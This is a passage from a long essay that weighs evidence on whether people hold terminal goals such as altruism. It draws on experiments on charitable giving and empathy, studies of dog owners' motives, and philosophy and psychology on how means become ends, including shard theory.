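About 18 of the original 40 turned down the $9 and gave something. A dictator who had planned to give $5 only for appearances could have left with $9 instead of $5. Those who stayed may have cared about the other student, though some perhaps thought slipping away would be even meaner than keeping the money openly.

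Dana and colleagues compare leaving the game to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also cite a 1973 study in which a caller who sounded African American phoned white liberals and conservatives, apparently by mistake. He said he had used his last dime and needed someone to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard his request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

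### A flyer on the door

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago. Some fundraisers collected for a well-regarded local children's hospital and others for an unfamiliar out-of-state charity. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit. Some of these flyers also had a box that households could tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

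When a flyer announced a fundraiser's visit, the share of households that opened the door fell from 41 per cent to about 37 per cent, and to about 32 per cent if the flyer had a box to tick to decline the visit. People who like giving should be more likely to be in when they know a fundraiser is coming. The plain flyer didn't reduce the share that gave, but the flyer with the box reduced it from 7 per cent to about 5 for the hospital, and from 5 per cent to about 3 for the other charity. Almost all of the lost gifts were of $10 or less.

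Some people may have wanted to give but not to talk to a stranger on the doorstep. They could have sent a cheque or given online, but only one household did.

DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated how much people disliked refusing. In their model, a person who answers the door weighs three things:

satisfaction = money kept + what the gift is worth to the giver − discomfort of giving too little

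They estimate the discomfort of giving nothing at about $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. Suppose this discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10. A man who cares nothing for the hospital will still refuse, because $10 is too much to pay to avoid $3.75 of discomfort. But a woman who values each of the first ten dollars the hospital receives at 70 cents will give $10, because she gets $7 of value and avoids $3.75 of discomfort, a total of $10.75. She would still have been $3 better off if she had missed the visit, since the gift itself is worth only $7 to her.

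Someone who would have avoided a door-to-door fundraiser may still care about the cause, but not enough to give without pressure. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit, and that three quarters of the people they approached had no altruism towards these charities. They caution that people may give under pressure at the door for different reasons than they give elsewhere. In an article for Oxford University Press (2012), they add that their results probably explain less about appeals by post.

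We also can't tell from the flyer whether the willing donors wanted to help sick children or to enjoy the feeling of giving. To separate these motives, Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) gave people money, let them choose a charity, and guaranteed that the charity would receive a fixed sum whatever they did. A gift couldn't increase the charity's total; it only reduced what the experimenters paid. About 57 per cent of people gave anyway, and the average gift was about a fifth of their money. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but the result suggests that many people give partly because they like giving.

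This evidence doesn't conflict with Batson's, because the dictators knew nothing about the other student's needs, whereas Batson's participants had just watched or read about one person in trouble. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson agreed that much helping isn't altruistic.

### Verdicts

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), thought the experiments had not refuted egoism, because an egoist can always suggest another inner reward that nobody has tested. They argued from evolution instead. A parent who wants only to avoid feeling anxious will look after a child only if the child's trouble causes enough anxiety and the parent believes that helping is the best way to relieve it. Since this leaves more to go wrong than wanting the child to be well, Sober and Wilson thought natural selection would probably have given parents a direct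 desire for their children's welfare, perhaps alongside selfish ones.

Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that natural selection could have built in the belief that helping relieves anxiety, so firmly that the belief hardly ever fails. If so, a parent who helps to relieve their own anxiety might be as reliable as one who helps for the child's sake. Sober and Wilson's argument gives some reason to expect altruism in parents, but it depends on which traits were available for natural selection to act on, and we don't know that.

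Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, judged that Batson's experiments had made real progress but had not settled the question. Batson was more confident, writing in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, seemed able to account for all the results.

Doris and colleagues reply that refuting egoism would not establish altruism. A student who offers to take Elaine's place might want above all to do her duty, or to follow a rule she grew up with, and have no terminal goal that concerns Elaine. She might also be acting from habit. Batson accepts that people may have moral principles as ultimate goals and that the evidence doesn't show whether they do.

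A general rule about helping people in pain doesn't explain the results very well, since it would apply equally whether or not Elaine shared the student's interests. But many societies teach people to look after their own kind first, and that rule would fit the results. So the experiments are stronger evidence against egoism than for altruism, although concern for Elaine seems the most natural explanation of why those ten students offered to take her shocks.

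An egoist can still combine the selfish explanations by saying that people help to avoid blame when someone is watching and to relieve their own sadness when nobody is. But to explain all the experiments this way, the egoist has to assume that whenever the experimenters remove one selfish reason for helping, another is strong enough to replace it. That is possible, but it becomes less believable with each new experiment.

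Even real concern for someone may be fairly weak. In a later version of the shock experiment, Batson, Karen O'Quin and colleagues (1983) told people that they would receive the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson thinks they wanted to spare the other person but wanted even more to avoid the pain. An egoist would say that they had never wanted to spare the other person for his or her own sake. Both accounts fit this result, so we need the experiments with milder shocks to choose between them.

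## What does the conduct of dog owners show?

Most of the people in Batson's experiments had only just heard of the person they could help. A dog owner lives with the same animal for years, so there is far more conduct to study, but the owner also benefits far more from the relationship. Researchers have studied owners for practical reasons, such as treating loneliness or setting safety rules for pet food, but some of their findings come close to the tests for goals A to D, which are the dog's own welfare, company, a pleasant feeling and the good opinion of others.

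### Three ways to care about dogs

"She loves dogs" can mean several things. A widow may be devoted to her elderly terrier and take no interest in other people's dogs. Her neighbour may like dogs in general, and buy another within a month whenever one dies. The widow's sister may be allergic to dogs and dislike their smell, yet give money every year to help shut down cruel breeders because she cares about the welfare of all dogs.

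Goal A, as defined so far, concerns one particular dog, so the widow may have it and her sister may not. The two sides in the 2022 argument were also discussing slightly different things, so both could be right about the same person. Quintin Pope thought that someone who grew up with dogs wouldn't want a future without any, which is a claim about liking dogs as a kind. The commenter who disagreed denied that the happiness of dogs is a terminal goal for most people, which sounds more like a claim about the welfare of all dogs.

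### A robot for company

If people want a dog only for company, anything that provides equally good company should do just as well. *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared visits from a living dog, visits from a robot dog and no visits. The living dog was a gentle mongrel called Sparky, and the robot was Sony's AIBO, which wags its tail and blinks its lights when someone pets it. The trial was small. The veterinary news outlet dvm360 reports 38 residents, while a later review, *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, gives 42 and describes weekly half-hour visits over eight weeks.

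Residents in both visited groups became less lonely than those who had no visits. They also reported similar attachment to Sparky and to AIBO on a questionnaire adapted from one for pet owners. The group visited by AIBO scored lower only on the questions about animal rights and welfare.

This favours B as an account of what lonely people get from a dog, since a machine with no welfare of its own provided much the same benefit. But the residents weren't giving up dogs of their own. A woman might feel less lonely with a robot and still refuse to exchange her dog for it, so A and C both remain possible. If people can become attached to a robot, a high attachment score doesn't show that an owner wants the animal's welfare for its own sake.

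The human visitor may also have caused some of the benefit. Sara Kiesler, a researcher on human-computer interaction, raised this objection in a Fox News report. To answer it, a trial needs a group that gets the visitor without the animal. In *A Pilot RCT to Examine the Impact of a Therapy Dog Intervention*, Gee, Townsend and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 older hospital patients to see a dog with its handler, the handler alone, or neither.

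Later evidence on robots is mixed. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined the AIBO trial with a trial of Paro, a robot seal. Each trial had found a drop in loneliness, but the combined estimate ranged from a large benefit to a slight harm. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* describes a study in which older adults felt less lonely after both one and two months with a robot pet.

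### Paying to keep a dog alive

In *Monetizing Bowser*, Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2019) set out to estimate the value of a dog's life for regulators to use. They asked 4,682 American owners to imagine a new dog flu and a vaccine that would cut their own dog's risk of dying from it over the next year. Each owner saw one price between $5 and $3,000 and said whether they would pay it, and a yes counted only if the owner was fairly sure.

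In the basic version, the flu killed suddenly. In others, the vaccine was less effective, the death was painful, or vaccinating one dog would on average save another dog too. Carlson and colleagues estimated these averages:

| What the vaccine does | Average owners would pay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk of sudden death from 12% to 2% | $676 | $90 |
| Cuts the risk of sudden death from 12% to 6% | $603 | $162 |
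| Cuts the risk of a painful death from 12% to 2% | $715 | $196 |
| Cuts the risk of sudden death from 12% to 2% and saves another dog | $784 | $126 |

Paying $676 to cut a dog's risk of death by 10 percentage points implies valuing its life at $6,760 ($676 divided by 0.10). Carlson and colleagues thought this was probably too low and recommended $10,000.

Owners with goal A, B or C would all pay something to keep their dog alive, so the basic figure doesn't distinguish between those goals. It is some evidence against D, because few neighbours would hear about a flu vaccine. The other versions are better tests. An owner who wants only company loses the same amount however the dog dies, while one who cares about the dog should pay more to prevent a painful death. An owner with goal C might also pay more, because they would hate to watch it. Paying extra to save another dog would suggest some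 concern for dogs in general, or at least some pleasure in helping them.

Both differences are in the direction we would expect if owners cared about dogs, and Carlson and colleagues treat this as a sign that owners took the questions seriously. But the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion about motives. Preventing a painful death adds $39, with a standard error of about $216, and saving another dog adds $108, with a standard error of about $155. Differences this large could easily arise by chance even if owners cared about neither.

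If owners want only company, those who live alone should be willing to pay more, and those with a second dog should be willing to pay less because they would still have one left. Carlson and colleagues found a clear effect of living alone in only one of the four versions, and no clear effect of having more than one dog in any of them. This is only mild evidence against B as a full explanation, because the estimates are rough and all of these answers are about imaginary money.

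Einav, Finkelstein and Gupta (2017), in *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?*, obtained records from a Californian animal hospital for 23 dogs that had died after treatment for lymphoma, a cancer. In the last month of a dog's life, owners spent on average 7.5 times as much on veterinary care as in an ordinary month, which would be about $1,370 instead of $183.

This does not prove goal A, even though a dying dog has little company left to give. The owners may not have known that this was the last month, and may have been paying for the chance of another year together. Some may have paid to avoid feeling guilty, or because a vet recommended it. The median, which is the spending of the owner in the middle of the group, also did not rise sharply. Einav and colleagues infer that most of the dogs died without expensive care and that a minority of owners accounted for the spike.

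The owners who spent the most did not necessarily care the most about their dogs. Someone who wants a dog's welfare for its own sake may have it put down rather than put it through another round of treatment, because it is suffering. Putting a dog down costs much less than treatment, and an owner who can't bear to lose the dog's company might be the one who keeps paying. The sample was also tiny, came from one hospital whose clients were probably richer than most, and left out owners who had never sought treatment.

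Einav and colleagues also found that, among US households that spent anything on pets, those with incomes above $70,000 spent 113 per cent more on them than those with incomes of $20,000 or less. So owners who could afford more alternatives to a pet didn't generally neglect the one they had. But people with more money spend more on most things, and the comparison would leave out anyone who had given up a dog to enjoy their wealth.

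### Your own pet or a stranger

Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine a bus about to hit both their pet and a foreign tourist, with time to save only one. Those without a pet imagined having one. About 40 per cent said they would save the pet. When the pet belonged to somebody else, the share fell to about 13 per cent.

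People were also less willing to save their pet when the human was closer to them. Among women, 45 per cent would save their pet over a foreign tourist, 27 per cent over a distant cousin, 12 per cent over their best friend and 5 per cent over a sibling. The figures for men were lower in every case.

D can't easily explain why someone would choose the pet over the tourist, since most people would think badly of someone who let a person die to save a dog. A few of those who chose the tourist mentioned what others would think. But B and C remain possible, because losing a pet means losing its company and grieving for it, while the death of an unknown tourist might be easier to live with.

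The drop from 40 to 13 per cent shows that at least a quarter of these people would save their own pet before a tourist but not someone else's, so the particular animal matters to them. They may still value it for more than what it gives them. A mother would save her own son before a neighbour's, and we don't usually conclude that she wants him for company. People may also value a pet more because they feel it is theirs, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership. Kirk (2019) used this concept to study what owners would pay for a pet's life-saving surgery.

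The 13 per cent who would save a stranger's pet would get no company from it, so they may care about animals in general, or unusually little about tourists. When people explained why they would save their own pet, 60 per cent mentioned their bond with it or with animals, and 2 per cent said that an animal's life matters as much as a human's. Another 27 per cent blamed the situation or the tourist, who they said should have been smart enough to get out of the way.

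Topolski and colleagues warn that people might act very differently if the bus were real. They also recruited some participants through a social website for pet owners, so the 40 per cent figure may be too high for the general public. A person who would save the tourist can still have goal A if a human life matters more to them.

### Loving an unhealthy breed

Many French bulldogs struggle to breathe because of their flat faces. In Swedish insurance records, their risk of dying from various respiratory problems was 14 to 70 times the risk for all breeds together. Anyone who cared about the welfare of dogs in general would presumably hesitate to pay a breeder to produce more of them. But the breed is very popular, and *The canine welfare, public health and environmental impact of systemic under-regulation* cites a study of British puppy advertisements in which 46.9 per cent were for breeds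 linked to disorders caused by their body shape.

In *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems*, Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues (2017) surveyed 846 Danish dog owners picked at random from a national register. The owners had French bulldogs, Chihuahuas, Cavalier King Charles spaniels (prone to heart disease) or cairn terriers, a healthier breed included for comparison. Owners of cairn terriers were the least attached to their dogs. 43 per cent strongly agreed that they would do almost anything to take care of their dog, compared with 62 per cent of French bulldog owners and 70 per cent of Chihuahua owners.

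These owners don't seem indifferent to the dogs they have. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that looking after a fragile dog may strengthen the owner's attachment. That would fit goal C if owners enjoy being needed, but it would also fit goal A, since people can come to care about someone by looking after them. Alternatively, Cairn terriers may be more aloof. As we saw with the robot, we can't tell from a strong attachment which goal is behind it.

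Sandøe and colleagues also suggest that some owners want status or attention from other people, which is goal D. *Expectations versus Reality of Designer Dog Ownership in the United States* raises the same possibility for fashionable crossbreeds. The Danish evidence is weak. Owners of the three less healthy breeds gave appearance more weight than owners of cairn terriers did, but the differences were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages ranged from 3.76 for cairn terriers to 4.16 for Cavaliers. An owner can also value a dog's appearance without wanting other people to admire it.

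In *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?*, Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs, mostly British and recruited online. Of these, 93 per cent said they would own the same breed again, though only 65.5 per cent would recommend it to a first-time owner. The most common reason for recommending the breed was that the dogs were loving, and other reasons included that they made their owners laugh or needed little exercise. These are mostly benefits to the owner, as B and C would predict, but people recommending a breed would probably mention such benefits whatever their own goals were.

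Owners' reasons against recommending the breed are more revealing. About 16 per cent of comments complained of the daily care the dogs needed and 10 per cent of how badly they coped alone. Many also mentioned overheating or trouble breathing, but only 2 per cent objected to what breeding does to the individual dog, and 3 per cent to bad breeding practices. One pug owner hesitated to get another because they didn't want an animal to suffer. We would expect this from somebody who cares about dogs beyond their own, but few owners wrote anything like it.

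A dog's illness does put some owners off getting the same breed again. In Packer and colleagues' survey, each additional breathing-related health problem roughly halved the odds that an owner would want the breed again. Among the Danish French bulldog owners, the estimated chance of definitely planning to buy the same breed fell from 31 per cent for those whose dog had no frequent problems to 12 per cent for those whose dog had two. Concern for the next dog would explain this, but so would a wish to avoid more vet's bills and sleepless nights.

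Some owners may not realise how unhealthy the breed is. They may think snoring is a charming habit, for example, and buy another bulldog because of that false belief rather than a lack of concern. In 2025, *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* reported on 452 owners of French bulldogs. Of the 370 who planned to get another dog, 81 per cent were likely to choose the same breed, and those who believed their own dog was healthier than other breeds were more likely to choose it again.

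But ignorance can't explain every case. *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?* (2026) reports interviews with owners of flat-faced dogs, many of whom knew that their dogs had unhealthy features and had chosen them anyway. One said that a dog didn't have to be completely healthy, as long as its skeleton was good enough for long walks. Another had agreed to get a "retropug", a pug with a longer nose, because her partner was upset when the dogs struggled to breathe. She said she could come to terms with that, since retropugs weren't ugly.

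These surveys are evidence that the owners like dogs of a certain kind, and evidence against the view that most of them give much weight to the welfare of all dogs. They are weaker evidence about goal A than they might seem, because someone choosing a puppy doesn't yet have a particular dog to love, and the puppy will have the same short nose whoever buys it. Buying it does harm by encouraging breeders to produce more. So a man can buy a French bulldog because he likes its face, come to want that dog's welfare for its own sake, and never think about the puppies that his money helped bring into the world. Some owners don't pay a breeder at all, since 22 per cent of the Danish Chihuahua owners and 15 per cent of the French bulldog owners had taken their dog from a previous owner.

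### What we still don't know about one owner

Imagine a woman with a French bulldog called Otto. She has paid for an operation to help him breathe, says she would do almost anything for him, would save him before a tourist, and plans to buy another French bulldog when he dies. She would fit in with the owners surveyed above, but we still wouldn't know why she looks after him. She may want Otto to be well for his own sake and also like the breed. She may want company in the evenings and find that bulldogs provide it. Or she may love to be needed, and Otto requires a lot of care because he can't be left alone or walked in the heat.

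We can't tell from the percentages which of these is true of Otto's owner. Even if most owners wanted company above all, she could be one of the others, and she probably has more than one of these goals. None of these studies followed an owner who lost the company, the feeling and the reputation in turn while the dog still needed help. A good test would be whether she would secretly pay for Otto's medicine if he had to live on a distant farm.

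Even then, we would have learned only about her feelings for Otto. To find out whether she cares about other dogs, we would need a different test, such as whether she buys another bulldog after seeing what he went through. If she doesn't, she may want to spare another dog the same suffering, or she may just not want to sit up at night again listening to one breathe.

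## Can a means become an end, and must there be a terminal goal at all?

Otto's owner may have bought him because she was lonely in the evenings, and may now want him to be well whether or not he keeps her company. If people can change in this way, an instrumental goal can become terminal, and we can't infer why she looks after her dog today from why she got him.

### The miser and the sailor

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought that means often become ends. His main example is money, which he considered no more desirable in itself than a pile of shiny pebbles. People connect it so closely with the things it buys that they come to want it for itself. Some would rather have it than spend it, and want it more as their other desires fade. Mill thought much the same happens with power and fame, although these also give some immediate pleasure. He also included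 virtue, since people at first behave well because it brings them pleasure or spares them pain, and some end up caring about virtue for itself.

Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to say that money becomes part of a miser's happiness. G. E. Moore replied in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill was contradicting himself, because by happiness Mill meant pleasure, and coins can't be part of a feeling. Suppose a thief replaces a miser's gold with painted lead and the miser never finds out. If he wanted the gold, he has lost what he wanted, but if he wanted only the pleasure of owning it, he has lost nothing. Dog owners with goals A and C differ in the same way, and Mill's phrase "part of happiness" doesn't distinguish between them.

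In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American personality psychologist Gordon Allport called the change from means to end "functional autonomy", which is still its best-known name. He meant that an adult's motive grows out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A musician who first practised because somebody had insulted his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody praises it.

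Allport's example of a mother is closest to the dog owner's case. She doesn't want her child, and at first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes he will support her when she is old. Over years of looking after him, she comes to love him. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him. She still sticks by him, although each of her original motives has gone or is now a reason not to.

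Allport also thought that people can become what they pretend to be, like a professional hostess who has to smile at guests and grows fond of a role she used to find tiresome. So an owner who makes a fuss of a dog only to impress the neighbours (goal D) might end up with goal A.

These are everyday examples rather than experiments, and an old motive may still be operating unseen. Allport was arguing against Sigmund Freud and the psychologist William McDougall, who both traced adult interests back to a few inborn drives. They could say that the banker no longer needs the sea for his wages but still needs it for something else, such as getting away from his family. The mother may stand by her son to avoid feeling guilty. Allport shows at most that certain motives have stopped operating, and we would need tests like those for the dog owner to rule out the others. But his opponents also have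 to say which hidden motive they mean. Otherwise, like some egoists, they can keep suggesting new ones forever.

McDougall objected more specifically that if practising a means turns it into an end, people should become passionate about walking and getting dressed, which they practise every day. Allport answered that only unfinished skills drive people. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of it and lose interest once walking is automatic, whereas nobody ever finishes learning music or science. This answer accounts well for the musician but less well for the sailor, who presumably knew how to sail and still missed the sea.

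### Stored value

Research on learning offers a more exact account of how people come to want a means directly. Ben, who goes to the dog only for the company that follows, could decide what to do in two ways. He could work out every evening, from the company he expects, that going to the dog is worth 9 to him. Or he could keep a single figure for how good it usually is to go to the dog, and adjust it a little after each visit:

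new figure = old figure + 0.1 × (what the visit turned out to be worth − old figure)

If the figure starts at 0 and every visit is worth 9, it rises to 0.9, then 1.71, and passes 5 (the worth of an evening's television) after eight visits. Eventually it settles close to 9. From then on, the dog seems worth visiting without Ben having to think about company at all.

The two methods lead to different behaviour if the visits stop bringing company. If Ben works things out afresh, he stays at home as soon as he hears the news. If he relies on the stored figure, it drops by a tenth after each disappointing visit and falls below 5 after the sixth. During those six evenings he behaves just like Anna, who wants the dog itself.

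There is good evidence that brains store value in roughly this way. Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of monkeys' brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. At first the cells fired when the monkey got juice. After training, they fired at the signal that came before the juice, and stopped firing if no juice followed. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) pointed out that this pattern of firing closely matches the quantity in brackets above, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected.

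An animal can also become attached to the means itself. Keller and Marian Breland (1961) trained a raccoon to drop coins into a box in return for food. When it had to deposit two coins at a time, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, although this only delayed its meal. The raccoon resembled Mill's miser, but the Brelands thought it was treating the coins like food that needed washing, so instinct probably explains much of its behaviour.

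Stored value explains how a person can want something without thinking about what it is for. It doesn't by itself produce a terminal goal, because the stored value falls once the thing stops leading to anything else the person values. In the terms used for formal models, Ben's value function has changed with experience while his reward function has stayed the same. For the dog to become an end for him, he would have to come to value something about it even without the company.

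### When people stop separating the two

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) say in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* that a person is intrinsically motivated to the extent that an activity and its goal have fused in their mind. Someone strolling in the park, for example, would find it odd to be asked what the stroll is for. The researchers give four causes of fusion: the activity has often gone together with the goal, the activity serves only that goal and nothing else leads to it, the activity and goal are alike, and the activity achieves the goal quickly.

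A lonely person's dog meets all of these conditions. It is there every evening, it is the only company in the house, being with it is itself a kind of company, and that company comes immediately.

Some of the evidence is about money, which psychologists usually treat as the opposite of an intrinsic motive. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, report that people paid to read a book extract enjoyed it more, and were more likely to go on reading in their free time, if they expected the money at once rather than in a month. Fishbach and Woolley add that pigeons become visibly excited as they peck for food, and seem to value pecking as an end in itself.

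A pigeon will generally stop pecking if the food stops for long enough, so an activity can seem like its own end and still depend on what it brings. Kruglanski and colleagues expect people to see a fused activity as especially useful for reaching the goal. According to a summary of the theory in *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees' intrinsic motivation*, a goal must also be active to affect how someone sees the activity.

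So fusion and functional autonomy predict different outcomes if a lonely dog owner makes many friends. On the fusion account, the dog should gradually lose some of its appeal because she no longer needs company. Allport would expect her to go on loving it, as the banker goes on loving the sea.

### Paying people for what they enjoy

An end can also seem to turn into a means. Edward Deci tried to bring this about in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In one experiment, 24 students worked on a block puzzle over three sessions, and in the second Deci paid half of them a dollar for each solution. He left the room for eight minutes in every session, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. The paid students spent an average of 248 seconds of this time on the puzzle in the first session and 198 in the last, when payment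 had stopped. The other students' average rose from 214 seconds to 242. With so few students, the difference could fairly easily have been due to chance, and Deci wrote only that interest "tended to decrease" after payment. Interest tended to rise after praise.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) found a clearer effect in 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star and a red ribbon if they drew, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put the pens out during free play. The children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 per cent for those who got it as a surprise and 16.7 per cent for those who got nothing.

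Researchers then argued for decades about whether this happens in general. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) pooled the experiments and concluded that the effect was minimal. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999), and found that people did less of an activity in their free time after being rewarded for doing it, finishing it or doing it well. The effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied the same year that the general harm was a myth.

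The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Part of the dispute was about whether to include boring tasks, in which people have no interest to lose. Cameron and colleagues found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. They also accepted that a reward could reduce interest in an enjoyable task if people expected it, could hold it in their hands, and didn't have to do especially well to get it.

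Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, pooled 142 experiments and mostly supported Deci's view. Money, prizes and other tangible rewards reduced free-time activity by 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of unrewarded people did more than the average rewarded person. Surprise rewards made no clear difference, and praise increased activity by 0.33 standard deviations. But Lehtivuori found no general effect of rewards on people's ratings of their own interest.

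That makes it harder to say that payment turned the activity from an end into a means. People who do less of a puzzle but say they like it as much as before may just want a rest. Fishbach and Woolley cite a 2017 study by Goswami and Urminsky in which effort dipped briefly after the bonuses stopped, then recovered. The result also occurs without money. When experimenters gave children a booklet that combined reading and colouring, and later took away either part, the children were less interested in the part that remained.

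Deci and Ryan explained the findings by proposing that people have lasting needs to feel competent and to feel that they are acting freely. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, earlier studies had found that choice increased people's interest in a task, while deadlines and surveillance generally reduced it. If Deci and Ryan are right, the children may have been drawing partly because it was their own idea, and the promised certificate spoiled that. Their deeper goals would have stayed the same throughout, and anyone who thought they wanted only to draw would have been slightly wrong from the start.

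### A dog bought for company

Suppose Otto's owner did buy him for company, but he is now old and deaf and sleeps most of the day in another room. She still gives him his pills and carries him downstairs, and she has turned down a holiday because he would be miserable in kennels.

Habit could explain the pills, but not so easily the decision about the holiday. Stored value could explain more, because she spent years learning that it was good to be with him. But stored value should fade with every evening that he offers nothing, so it is much less likely to be the whole explanation after a year of nursing him than after a week. She may be trying to avoid guilt (goal C), which doesn't fade in the same way, or she may have come to want him to be well for his own sake.

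But her goals could also change over a year. Like the mother in Allport's example, Otto's owner may have acquired goal A only by looking after him. In that case, we would learn what she wants now but not what she wanted when he was young and lively.

People's reasons for starting something often don't explain why they continue. Fishbach and Woolley asked people in January about their New Year's resolutions. How much people enjoyed working on a resolution predicted whether they had stuck to it two months later, but how important it was to them did not. Similarly, someone who bought a dog for exercise or to teach her children responsibility may keep it for a reason she hadn't thought of when she bought it.

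### Ends that people revise or make up

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the assumption we have made so far, that at any given time a person has some list of things they want for their own sake. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people can't judge an end apart from the means it requires, and that every end they reach becomes a condition for whatever they do next. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people start burning down houses to get more. They are absurd because they fix on the pork and ignore the loss of the houses. Sensible people revise their ends as they find out what the means involve.

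A defender of terminal goals can accept the moral of the story, because Yudkowsky's model assigns a low value to "pork for dinner and no house" as a whole, even if the pork is good in itself. But Dewey also seems right about how people find out what they want. Someone may sincerely want a dog, then discover after a month of being woken at five by a puppy that they wanted something different.

Psychologists have found that even simple preferences can depend on how we ask about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets such as these:

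| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

People offered a safe bet and a long shot often chose to play the safe bet. But when asked for their lowest selling price for each, they often asked more for the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to show that careless experiments had produced the effect, but they found it again after removing every flaw they could think of.

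A common explanation is that asking people for a price makes them start from the amount they could win, while asking them to choose makes them think about their chances. On this view, people construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind rather than look up one they already have. So an owner who would choose her dog's operation over a new sofa might still name a lower price for the operation than for the sofa.

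But the two bets are worth almost the same on average, so a small difference in the question can easily change which one people favour. All of these people preferred winning money to losing it, whichever way they were asked. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people lack exact, ready-made rates of exchange between the things they want, but much weaker evidence that they don't want anything for its own sake.

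### Many influences, or one goal on top

Quintin Pope, who thought that a dog lover's values would survive a great increase in power, explains where such values might come from in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), written with Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher. They suggest that a value is an influence on decisions, or "shard", that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in circumstances like those in which the person learned it. For instance, a baby who tastes juice becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the juice. Over time, this grows into a small juice-seeking part of the child's mind, which affects the child's decisions a lot when there is juice on the table but hardly at all during a bath.

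"Reward" here means a signal in the brain that strengthens what came before it, not a number in a reward function. On this theory, a person who learned to love dogs through the pleasure of stroking them need not be seeking that pleasure. Learning through pleasure may have produced a concern for the dogs themselves.

The theory could explain why Otto's owner would do almost anything for him and yet buy another French bulldog. Her concern for dogs developed while she was with a dog, so it may not influence her when she looks at photographs of puppies on a breeder's website.

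In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that values affect which plans come to mind as well as how people choose between them. If you ask someone how to get their mother out of a burning building, they think of the fire brigade, without having to consider and reject blowing up the building so that her body flies out. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people also tend to think of whatever is easy or familiar, which we wouldn't call a value. Pope answered that we call a tendency a value when other people encourage it in us and we want to keep it ourselves. Most programmers would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but wouldn't take one that made them worse people.

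After Otto died, his owner would probably accept a pill that cured her of waking at seven. If she refused one that would stop her caring about him, her concern for him would be more than a habit. But she might refuse it to keep enjoying his company, so her refusal wouldn't show whether she values him as an end or a means.

Pope defends his picture of learning largely by comparing brains with artificial neural networks. That comparison may be a good one, but it doesn't show that human values divide into shards. It also isn't easy to tell a person with many shards from a person with many terminal goals whose importance varies with the situation.

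In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist describes a mind controlled by one fixed goal. All of its intelligence goes into pursuing that goal, which it cannot change. He argues that people aren't like this. They think about what to want with the same abilities they use to think about everything else, and sometimes they change their minds. For example, a woman can read a book about how breeders treat dogs, decide that she has cared about the wrong things, and live differently.

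She may have been serving some higher goal all along, such as being a good person, and only changed her mind about how to achieve it, but we would need evidence for that goal as much as for any other. In any case, a terminal goal doesn't have to be permanent. If nostalgebraist is right, there may be no single goal that explains everything someone does, but she can still want her dog to be well for its own sake.

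### Where explanations stop

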